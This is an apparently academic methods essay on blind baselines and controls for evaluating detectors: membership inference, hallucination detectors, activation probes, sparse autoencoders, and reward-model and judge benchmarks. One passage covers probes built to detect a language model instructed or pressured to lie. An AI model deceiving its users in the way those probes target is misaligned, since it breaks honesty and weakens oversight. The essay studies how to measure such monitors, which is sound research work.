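Processing data after a random split can make the two halves differ. For example, evaluators often delete non-members that overlap with the training data. Wang and colleagues consider a document that occurs twice. If both copies fall into the training half, developers who remove duplicates there keep only one. If both fall into the non-member half, both remain, because the evaluator compares that half only with the training data. Meeus and others found that a bag-of-words classifier could reach an AUROC of up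 to 0.86 on some data processed this way.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members with non-members instead of relying on a random split. They tested nine kinds of text on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. They kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, then searched that data for members with similar word frequencies, total length and, where available, dates and quality scores. A blind bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text. The best attack, Zlib, averaged 0.68. It compares the model's error on a text with the text's size after ordinary compression, which partly corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway.

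The results differ greatly between kinds of text, which can't be seen from the average. On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, Zlib reached 0.89 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 with the 32-billion-parameter one, while the blind classifier stayed at 0.52 there. With 1,040 problems in each group, it is hard to explain these results except by training on the problems.

The weaker results are less certain. The overlap filter removed non-members full of stock phrases but no members, and language models give stock phrases a high probability whether or not they trained on the text. Matching word frequencies should reduce this difference but may not remove it, since the same words can form common or rare phrases. On web text, where the more effective attacks average 0.62, each group has only 150 texts, so the null standard deviation is at least 0.033 and a word-counting classifier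 can't learn much. Its score of 0.49 is therefore weak evidence that the groups are alike.

### Hallucination detectors and the text of the answer

Many detectors of false answers, or hallucinations, use a language model's internal activations, which their developers say reveal when the model is wrong. A blind baseline uses only the text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. It covered twelve language models and tested the full set of methods on one of them. Four of the collections supply ready-made answers, one correct and one false, and according to the preprint both appear in the prompt. For the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote the answers freely, and people or another model labeled them.

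Their text baseline measures how many distinctive words an answer shares with the reference answer. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the collections with ready-made answers, and they put it at about 0.50 on the two freely generated ones. They flag any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's. Two rows from their check of the highest scores show how this differs from a permutation test:

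| Collection | Method | AUROC | Mean after shuffling | Gap to text baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Perturbation contrast | 0.970 | 0.495 | −0.005 | Artifact |
| HaluBench | DRIFT | 0.915 | 0.500 | +0.144 | Validated |

The shuffled means are nearly the same in both rows, as they would be for any finished detector. Only the comparison with the text baseline distinguishes the two results.

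The rows illustrate the logic better than they describe the methods, because the preprint's tables contradict each other. In its main table, perturbation contrast scores 0.54 on HaluEval, not 0.970. The same table gives the text baseline a score of 0.77 on HaluBench, not about 0.50, and gives it no score on RAGTruth. In the text, all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Until Hussain and Kantarcioglu resolve these conflicts, the claim that no method works on RAGTruth isn't safe to repeat.

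The label "artifact" is also too strong. Where the text baseline scores 0.98, the 0.05 rule flags even a perfect detector, because AUROC can't exceed 1. A flag on HaluEval therefore means that results on that collection can't separate good detectors from bad ones. The shortcut also doesn't explain all the scores there, since 15 of the 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval in the main table and evidently don't use it.

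The text baseline also needs the reference answer, which a detector in real use doesn't have. The meaning of a high baseline score depends on what the tested detector could read. If its prompt contained both answers, it had the same information as the baseline, and a baseline score of 0.98 reveals a serious leak. If it was given only the question and one answer, the baseline had more information. In that case, a detector that really recognized false statements would also match the baseline, so a tie would be no reason for suspicion. For a claim about real use, the blind baseline should get only the question and the answer under test.

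Rerunning the same method on different data gives better evidence because it tests the suspicion directly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu retested DRIFT, their classifier of changes in activations between layers, on HaluEval with answers that the model wrote itself. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But this also replaced falsehoods written by ChatGPT with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to recognize, so the missing answer key may not account for the whole drop.

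Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores on RAGTruth in *OpenHalDet*. They had each model write fresh answers and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. The detector PRISM reached 0.80 with one model and MIND reached 0.84 with another, compared with 0.39 and 0.51 in the main table of PARALLAX. The studies used different models, answers and labels, any of which could explain the gap. None of the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet is a blind rule based on length or word counts, so we can't tell how much of the 0.84 the text alone would have provided.

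Response length is an obvious baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors on question answering, proposes it as a simple and effective detector, though it notes that long answers can be accurate. It also finds that detectors look much better when the labels come from word overlap with a reference answer than when a language model judges factual accuracy.

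These findings may be related, because an overlap score can label a correct answer false just for being long. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.29. With a cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination, while "Paris" alone gets a perfect score. A detector that responds only to length would then predict the labels well because of errors in the labels, not because of how the answers were chosen.

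### Building a blind baseline

Six baselines cover most of the shortcuts in these examples.

| Baseline | What it reads | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of words | One class is longer, or the labeling rule penalizes long answers |
| Date | The latest date or citation year in the text | The classes come from different periods |
| Source | The website, author, file format or model that wrote the text | One source supplies most of the positives |
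| Topic | A subject category | Base rates differ between subjects |
| Bag of words | Counts of words and short strings | The classes differ in vocabulary or formatting, perhaps in ways nobody suspected |
| Prompt only | The question without the answer | Some questions attract more false answers than others |

The procedure is as follows.

1. Write down which information the detector supposedly uses. Give the baselines anything else that the detector could read, and nothing that it couldn't.
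2. Start with the rules that need a single number or category. Choose the direction of each rule on the training items, since false answers can be longer in one collection and shorter in another.
3. Train the bag-of-words and prompt-only classifiers on the same labeled items as the detector. Keep related texts, such as those by one author, on the same side of the split.
4. Use the detector's metric. A classifier that is good on average may be poor at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a search for rare strings often does better.
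5. Choose the strongest baseline on the training items, and compare it with the detector on the same test items in a paired test. A fixed margin such as 0.05 can't replace this test.

If the prompt-only baseline predicts false answers well, a detector may have learned which questions are hard. That is useful for deciding when to consult a person, but it doesn't show that the detector can tell a false answer from a true one.

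A low baseline score rules out only the differences that the baseline could detect. *FiMMIA* found LAION-MI mostly free of such differences, although Das and colleagues had already beaten the best attack on that dataset with a baseline. The results probably differ because *FiMMIA*'s image classifiers use visual features, while Das and colleagues searched the captions for rare characters, which affect only a few items.

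### When a detector only matches the blind baseline

A detector that ties with a blind baseline doesn't necessarily use the shortcut. It may detect real traces of training and reach an AUROC of 0.80 on a dataset where the date alone also gives 0.80. Because of the tie, the score doesn't show whether the detector finds those traces.

Combining the detector's score with the baseline's is an easy way to check whether the detector adds information. Suppose that each score has an AUROC of 0.80 and is normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, and that the scores are independent within each class. Their sum then has an AUROC of 0.88. If the detector's score only repeats the baseline's information, the combination stays at 0.80. A gain on held-out items shows that the detector has information this baseline lacks, though that information could come from another shortcut.

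A detector that scores well below the blind baseline may still be useful, because a shortcut in the data can lower its score. Shi and colleagues built a second version of their benchmark with the same non-members but randomly chosen, unmatched members. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUROC of an attack based on the model's average error by 0.29 and lowered the AUROC of Zlib by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A poorly matched dataset can make a method look better or worse than it is, and subtracting the blind baseline's score wouldn't correct the result.

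Matching the classes on chosen features shows whether the detector still works when those features no longer differ between them. If its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 after matching on date and wording, it probably depended on them, provided the matched items aren't harder in some other respect. If its AUROC stays at 0.80, date and wording weren't responsible for its performance, but any unmatched feature might be.

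Random assignment removes that doubt. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing membership in the training data with a medical treatment. Training a model many times, each time tossing a coin to decide whether to include a given text, is a randomized trial. Training once with many randomly included texts takes less compute, but each text then affects the scores of all the others. The paper's guarantees for this case require a training procedure whose resulting model changes little when one text changes. Collecting members and non-members after training is an observational study, in which the kind of text influences both its membership and its score.

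Statisticians can adjust an observational study for differences between the groups only if the recorded features capture everything that influences both membership and score, and if every kind of text had some chance of being in either group. A strict cutoff date violates the second condition if the date itself matters. A model from 2022 can't have been trained on a page written in 2023, so reweighting can't correct for the difference in dates. If texts are instead included in the training data at random, an ordinary permutation test is a valid test of whether training affects the scores, because nothing else can explain a systematic difference between the groups.

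When testing a hallucination detector, an evaluator cannot randomly assign which of a model's answers are true. The evaluator can partly make up for this by drawing several answers to each question from the same model and comparing the true and false ones within each question. This keeps topic, date and difficulty the same. The evaluator still has to match the length and style of the answers, and the comparison excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

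## Controls for detectors trained on a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes for deception in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model about 200 factual statements as if they were its own answers, each once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. They averaged one layer's activations over each statement, leaving out the end so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They then trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, to predict which instruction the model had received.

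A probe's score depends on both what the network represents and what the classifier can learn from the training labels. A linear classifier with d inputs can usually separate any d+1 examples perfectly, however arbitrary their labels. Activation vectors often have thousands of entries, so a perfect fit to 400 training examples isn't evidence about what the network represents. Testing on held-out data solves most of this problem if the training and test sets are properly split, but it doesn't show whether the probe memorized something incidental or whether the network's training contributed to the result.

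| Control | What the evaluator replaces | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on shuffled labels | The link between examples and labels | Information leaks from the test data into the fitting |
| Control task | The real property, by an arbitrary but consistent one | The probe can memorize recurring words, people or topics |
| Untrained network | The learned weights | The property is easy to read from the input itself |
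| Random directions or features | The learned features | The metric rewards having many features to choose from or combine |

### Refitting on shuffled labels

The evaluator shuffles the labels before splitting the data and then repeats every step that used them, including the choice of layer, the fitting and the scoring. The AUROC averaged over shuffles should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher value points to leakage. Shuffling only the test labels of a finished probe can't reveal leakage, because the average is then 0.5 with or without it.

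Suppose 40 people each contribute 50 recordings, all recordings from one person share a label, and every person has recordings in both the training and test sets. A probe can then predict the label by recognizing the person. If the evaluator shuffles labels between people, so that each person's 50 recordings still share a label, the probe can still do this, and a shuffled AUROC close to 1 reveals the leak. If the evaluator shuffles labels between individual recordings, no person has a consistent label, so the average AUROC returns to 0.5 and the leak stays hidden. It also stays hidden if the evaluator fits the probe on shuffled labels but scores it against the true ones.

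*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applied this control to probes on large networks pretrained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The table shows four of the six tests, which cover two of the networks, BIOT and REVE.

| Task | Network | AUROC | Mean after shuffling (standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 (0.073) | 0.0099 |
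| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 (0.090) | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 (0.106) | 0.0990 |
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 (0.010) | 0.0099 |

Nine of the 100 shuffles reached 0.670, which gives a p-value of 10/101, or 0.099. None reached 0.836, which gives 1/101, or 0.0099, the smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles. If the evaluator corrects for six tests by dividing the 0.05 threshold by six, the new threshold is 0.0083, and no result could pass. The evaluator would need at least 119 shuffles.

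The shuffled means are all close to 0.5, so there is no sign of leakage. This holds even for the REVE dementia probe, which had 38,912 inputs for 59 people and could therefore fit any labels perfectly in training.

The spread of 0.106 is wider than the usual formula would give. For finished scores on 36 people with one disease and 23 with the other, averaged over five test folds, that formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.08. An AUROC of 0.670 would then have a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.099. Refitting widens the null because the five probes share most of their training data. If a shuffled labeling lines up by chance with a real difference between people, such as age, all five probes can learn it. The refitted null is therefore safer for cross-validated results.

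Zare's main REVE result on this task is 0.767, not 0.670, and comes from a probe that used four-second stretches of recording. The shuffled-label test, which gave a p-value of 0.099, used one averaged vector per person, so it did not test the 0.767 result.

### Control tasks

Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a harder control for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

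To test a probe that detects false statements about 100 cities, an evaluator could toss a coin for each city and give every statement about that city the same random label. Suppose the probe has an accuracy of 0.95 on the truth labels and 0.90 on the coin-toss labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 0.05, so it could have reached most of its accuracy on the truth labels by memorizing cities, if some cities have mostly false statements. If its accuracy on the coin-toss labels were 0.55 instead, memorization would be a much less likely explanation.

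The evaluator can respond by using a simpler probe or by keeping all statements about a city on the same side of the train-test split. With that split, accuracy on the control task should fall to 0.5, since the coin toss for Paris doesn't help predict the one for Lima. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the network fails to represent truth, because a network can represent both the city and the truth of the statement, and a powerful probe will find both.

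### The same probe on an untrained network

A probe can pass both of these controls only because the property is easy to read from the input, whatever the network has learned. To check for this, the evaluator gives the same architecture random weights, runs the same inputs through it and fits the same kind of probe. Zare did this for several tasks and also fitted classifiers to hand-designed features, such as the signal's power in different frequency bands.

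| Task | Network | Pretrained | Untrained | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.734 |

BIOT's score of 0.836 was higher than all 100 scores obtained with shuffled labels, so it depends on the real diagnoses. But an untrained BIOT does just as well, so the score gives no reason to think that pretraining helped. A modest benefit from pretraining is still possible, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 6.0 percentage points and Zare tried only one set of random weights.

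Untrained networks can do this well because random layers keep the information in their input and mix it in nonlinear ways, and a probe can often find a useful mixture. The nonlinearity probably matters a great deal. On the seizure task, Zare also tried a random linear projection of the raw signal, which reached only 0.505. Brain waves can start at any point in their cycle, so a weighted sum of the raw signal tends to cancel out, while a nonlinear layer can respond to the strength of the wave. Pretrained REVE is 29 points ahead of the random projection but 10 points ahead of its own untrained architecture. The untrained network is the better control for a claim about pretraining.

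In the last row of the table, pretraining seems to hurt performance, though the set-up may be responsible. Zare fed these recordings to the network in volts, without the standardization used on the other tasks. EEG signals are some tens of microvolts, so the inputs may have been far smaller than those the pretrained weights were fitted to.

Zare concludes that no task supports a general claim that the networks transfer knowledge of disease between clinical populations. Even the seizure result is uncertain, because a stronger classifier on hand-designed features reached 0.739 and the interval for REVE's lead over it runs from −0.4 to 11.2 points.

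### Random features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, represents one recognizable concept, which would let a single feature serve as a detector.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three partly random variants. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The first variant had a frozen decoder with random directions, and the second had a frozen encoder with random weights. In the third, "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder directions could change during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more. Everything else in each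 variant was trained as usual.

The best partly random versions score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In this test, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single most relevant feature classifies a concept, the partly random versions score 0.69 and the trained SAE scores 0.72. On causal editing, the partly random versions score 0.73 and the trained SAE scores 0.72. This test swaps feature values, for instance between Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether only the country changes in the language model's output.

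The paired figures come from different variants. These are the results for one common type of SAE, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
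| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single variant matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen variant nearly matches it on interpretability, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features score above 0.7. The causal editing score averages whether the target changed and whether everything else stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. On a later layer and on a second language model, the trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the baseline, so matching them there means little.

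The soft-frozen variant is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. Training can therefore move these directions a long way towards real features, and the tie on causal editing depends on this variant.

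"Match" also overstates the statistical result. With three training runs per version, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The other comparisons don't establish equality, since three runs can easily miss a real difference. The results support a narrower but still damaging finding, that an SAE with random directions gets 87% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing on one-feature probing. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will probably fit a given concept fairly well by chance.

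In a second evaluation, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not hold for language models.

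Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but people debated an earlier result of the same kind. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs gave similarly interpretable features on trained and untrained language models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues later retitled the paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which also places the problem in the scoring.

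### Folded AUROC

A high value of a random feature may go with either class, so some evaluators might report max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), which turns 0.35 into 0.65. This folded AUROC can't fall below 0.5, so its chance level must be above 0.5. If the ordinary AUROC of an uninformative score is roughly normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ, the folded one averages 0.5 + σ√(2/π), or about 0.5 + 0.8σ.

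For 10 positives and 90 negatives, σ is 0.097 and the chance level of folded AUROC is 0.58. Folding raises the score needed for p < 0.05 from 0.66 to 0.69. Averaging over many tasks makes the problem worse because it reduces the noise but not the bias. Over 50 independent tasks of this size, useless probes would have a mean folded AUROC of 0.58 with a standard error of 0.008, so a comparison with 0.5 would wrongly show overwhelming evidence that the probes work.

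Natarajan and colleagues didn't fold their results. On a set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie, their baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A specialized probe, chosen with hindsight as the best on that set, reached 0.697. Folding would turn the baseline's 0.374 into 0.626 and cut the improvement from 0.323 to 0.071. But someone who deployed the baseline probe would get the unfolded 0.374, because they wouldn't know that its scores needed reversing.

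The evaluator should choose the direction on the training data and report the ordinary AUROC on the test data. If folding (reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC) is unavoidable, the permutation test must also fold every shuffled result.

### What a failed control means

If random features score as well as learned ones on a metric, a good score on it isn't evidence of learning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still have learned something, and Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves.

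*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of how language models predict the outcomes of clinical trials, illustrates the difference. A probe on SAE features was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a probe on random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed. The interval ran from −1.2 to 4.9, so by this measure the SAE might have learned nothing. The researchers also picked the best single feature for each attribute of a trial on half of the data and scored it on the other half. SAE features had a mean F1 of 0.399, compared with 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for the network's individual neurons. The interval for the SAE's lead over random directions was 0.14 to 0.22, far from zero.

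The two results are compatible because a probe can combine many random directions into a useful one, even when none of them is useful alone. The number of random directions therefore matters. In predicting the number of participants in a trial, the SAE features beat 107 random directions but not 408. A random control should have as many features as the system being tested, and the same freedom to select and combine them.

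Reproducibility can also distinguish learned features from random ones when interpretability scores can't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 get high interpretability scores, but their features don't recur when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, whereas some features from the trained GPT-2 do.

How much a failed control matters depends on the claim. BIOT's AUROC of 0.836 may be enough for someone who only wants to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, although the hand-designed features would work as well with fewer resources. But the untrained network scored 0.835, so BIOT's score doesn't support the claim that pretraining taught the network something about Alzheimer's disease.

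## Chance levels and simple rules on reward-model and judge benchmarks

Benchmarks for reward models present a prompt with two or more answers and count how often the model gives the best answer the highest score. Many of the same benchmarks are used to test judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers. The baselines here are simpler than the controls for probes. They are guessing and rules that use only an answer's length or formatting. Guessing doesn't always score 50%, though people tend to assume it does.

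### One correct answer among two or four

The first RewardBench, from 2024, pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer, so random scoring is right 50% of the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) lowered this to 25% in five of the six domains of *RewardBench 2* by grouping each correct answer with three incorrect ones. They did this to leave more room for improvement and to keep scores on the hardest domains further from chance.

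A score of 35% is well below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs, but above the 25% expected on sets of four. One reward model scored 35.0% on sets of four in the Precise Instruction Following domain, whose prompts include conditions such as answering without the letter u. With 160 prompts, the standard deviation under guessing is 3.4 percentage points, so the model's score is almost three standard deviations above chance.

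The four-answer format also makes the benchmark look harder than its questions are. Reward models usually learn from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the odds that one answer beats the other. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. Extended to four answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 9/(9+1+1+1), or 75%, chance of picking the correct one. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench. Harder prompts probably explain some of that drop, but going from two answers to four could lower a good model's score by 15 points without any change in difficulty. Rescaling by chance doesn't remove the effect, since 90% on pairs becomes 0.80 and 75% on sets of four becomes 0.67.

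The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. One part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The other part depends on whether the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers, so a reward model loses credit if it strongly prefers "red" to "green".

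A random ranking of c correct and w wrong answers places every correct answer above every wrong one with probability 1/C(c+w, c). This is 1/6 for two correct and two wrong answers, and 1/120 for seven correct and three wrong. The condition on the gaps has no such formula because it depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. An evaluator can estimate the chance level for this condition by shuffling a model's real rewards among the answers to each question. The headline score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so its chance level would be about 21% instead of 25% if guessing scored zero on Ties.

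The best reward model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, but 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%.

### Asking a judge twice

Many judges favor an answer because of its position. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents each of its 350 pairs twice, swapping the order the second time. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to a question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. A judge gets credit for a pair if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and two ties both count as wrong.

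Under this rule, the chance level depends on how the judge guesses.

| How the judge guesses | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Tosses a new coin for each order | 25% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and keeps the same answer after the swap | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% |
| Always declares a tie | 0% |
| Picks first, second or tie with equal probability each time | 33% |

All five results follow from the formula (1−i)/2, where i is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself or declares two ties.

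Tan and colleagues use 50% as their random baseline. That suits a guesser that keeps its choice when the order of the answers is swapped, but it is too high for a judge whose choice depends on the order. They report that most judges fine-tuned for the task fall well below this baseline, which they attribute to inconsistent verdicts, ties, invalid outputs and truncated answers. A score below 50% under this rule therefore doesn't mean that a judge prefers wrong answers. JudgeLM-7B, for example, scores 25% and is inconsistent on 60% of pairs.

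The choice of baseline can also hide clear evidence of skill. A judge that Skywork fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B gets 187 of the 350 pairs right, or 53.4%. Against a 50% baseline, the one-sided p-value is about 0.1. But the judge gave contradictory verdicts on 66 pairs and never declared a tie, so all 187 correct verdicts came from the other 284 pairs. Random guessing on those 284 pairs would get 142 right on average, and would get at least 187 right less than once in ten million attempts.

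Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect their verdicts, and their chance level on JudgeBench is 50%. Judges can give contradictory verdicts when the order changes, and JudgeBench marks these as wrong, which puts judges at a disadvantage in the comparison. Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 62.3%, nine points more than the judge from the same base model. If a coin toss settled the judge's 66 contradictory pairs, its expected score would be 62.9%, and the gap would disappear. Marking contradictions as wrong is reasonable when users need a judge that ignores order, but the nine-point gap doesn't show that the reward model is better at recognizing correct answers.

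A strong preference for one position pushes the score close to zero. With a simple prompt, Mistral 7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%. A guesser that picked the first answer 89% of the time and the second 11% would score 0.89 × 0.11, or about 10%.

Results from a single order need the ordinary 50% baseline, even on the same questions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and asked about each pair once for their main measure of agreement. GPT-4o-mini got 67.6% of JudgeBench right this way, compared with a two-order score of 50.0% in the original paper. Most of the gap seems to come from the scoring rule. When a judge contradicts itself, it is right in one of the two orders, so its two-order score is its average single-order accuracy minus half its rate of contradiction. They also found that GPT-4o-mini changed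 its verdict on 38.0% of pairs after a swap. Subtracting half of that from 67.6% gives 48.6%, close to the original result despite the different prompts.

By this calculation, the strongest judges of spring 2026 score close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of pairs in a single order and changed its verdict on 2.0% when the order was reversed, which suggests a two-order score of about 95%. The best judge that Tan and colleagues list, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 80.9%.

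### Rules that prefer length or formatting

A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" is a null model for a reward model because it uses no information about correctness. It can still score well above 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A reward model with 65% accuracy on held-out pairs from such data may therefore beat a word count by only a few points.

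Evaluators should run the length rule on every pair instead of comparing average lengths. In JudgeBench, correct answers average 562 tokens (words or parts of words) and incorrect ones 561, and Tan and colleagues conclude that length doesn't confound the results. The similar averages support that conclusion but don't guarantee it. If the correct answer were ten tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 90 tokens shorter in the tenth, the averages would be equal, but the length rule would score 90% by picking the longer answer.

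*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates style from correctness. It includes each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. On the easy split, the correct answer has the richer style. On the normal split, both answers have the same style, and on the hard split, the incorrect answer has the richer one.

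A rule that always prefers the richer style scores 100% on the easy split and 0% on the hard one. On the normal split it has no preference, so breaking ties with a coin toss gives it 50% there and 50% overall. The benchmark's formula counts a pair as correct only if the correct answer has a strictly higher reward, so without the coin toss the rule would get 0% on the normal split and average 33%.

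The length rule behaves slightly differently because answers in the same style still differ in length. Among the detailed plain-text answers to chat prompts, incorrect ones average 406 tokens and correct ones 351, so preferring the longer answer probably scores below 50% on these pairs.

The table compares the style rules with real reward models. The last two columns estimate the factors by which correctness and richer style each multiply the odds that the model prefers an answer. The odds that it prefers the correct answer equal the correctness factor times the style factor on the easy split, and the correctness factor divided by the style factor on the hard split, so the two accuracies are enough to calculate both factors.

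| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefer the richer style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | unlimited |
| Prefer the plainer style | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard (2026) | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
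| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge (2026) | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge (2026) | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, debiased (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the Skywork model's 46.6% on the hard split is below random guessing, but its 74.7% on the normal split shows that it often recognizes the correct answer. On the hard split, its preference for richer style slightly outweighs its preference for correct answers, so the two nearly cancel. Random scoring would give a similar result on the hard split, but it would also give about 50% on the other two.

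The odds calculation is rough because it treats all prompts as equally difficult. We can check it against the normal split, which it doesn't use. For the Skywork model, odds of 2.7 to 1 predict 73% on that split, close to the observed 74.7%. The prediction for the debiased Gemma model is less accurate, at 66% compared with an observed 69.1%.

An improvement in the average can come with a stronger style bias. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines its activations for an answer into a single score. On the small language model Phi-3.5-mini, this raised the average from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered the hard score from 34.7% to 21.1%. The normal split shows that the model got better at recognizing correct answers, but its preference for richer style grew much more. This matters to anyone choosing between the two versions to train a language model.

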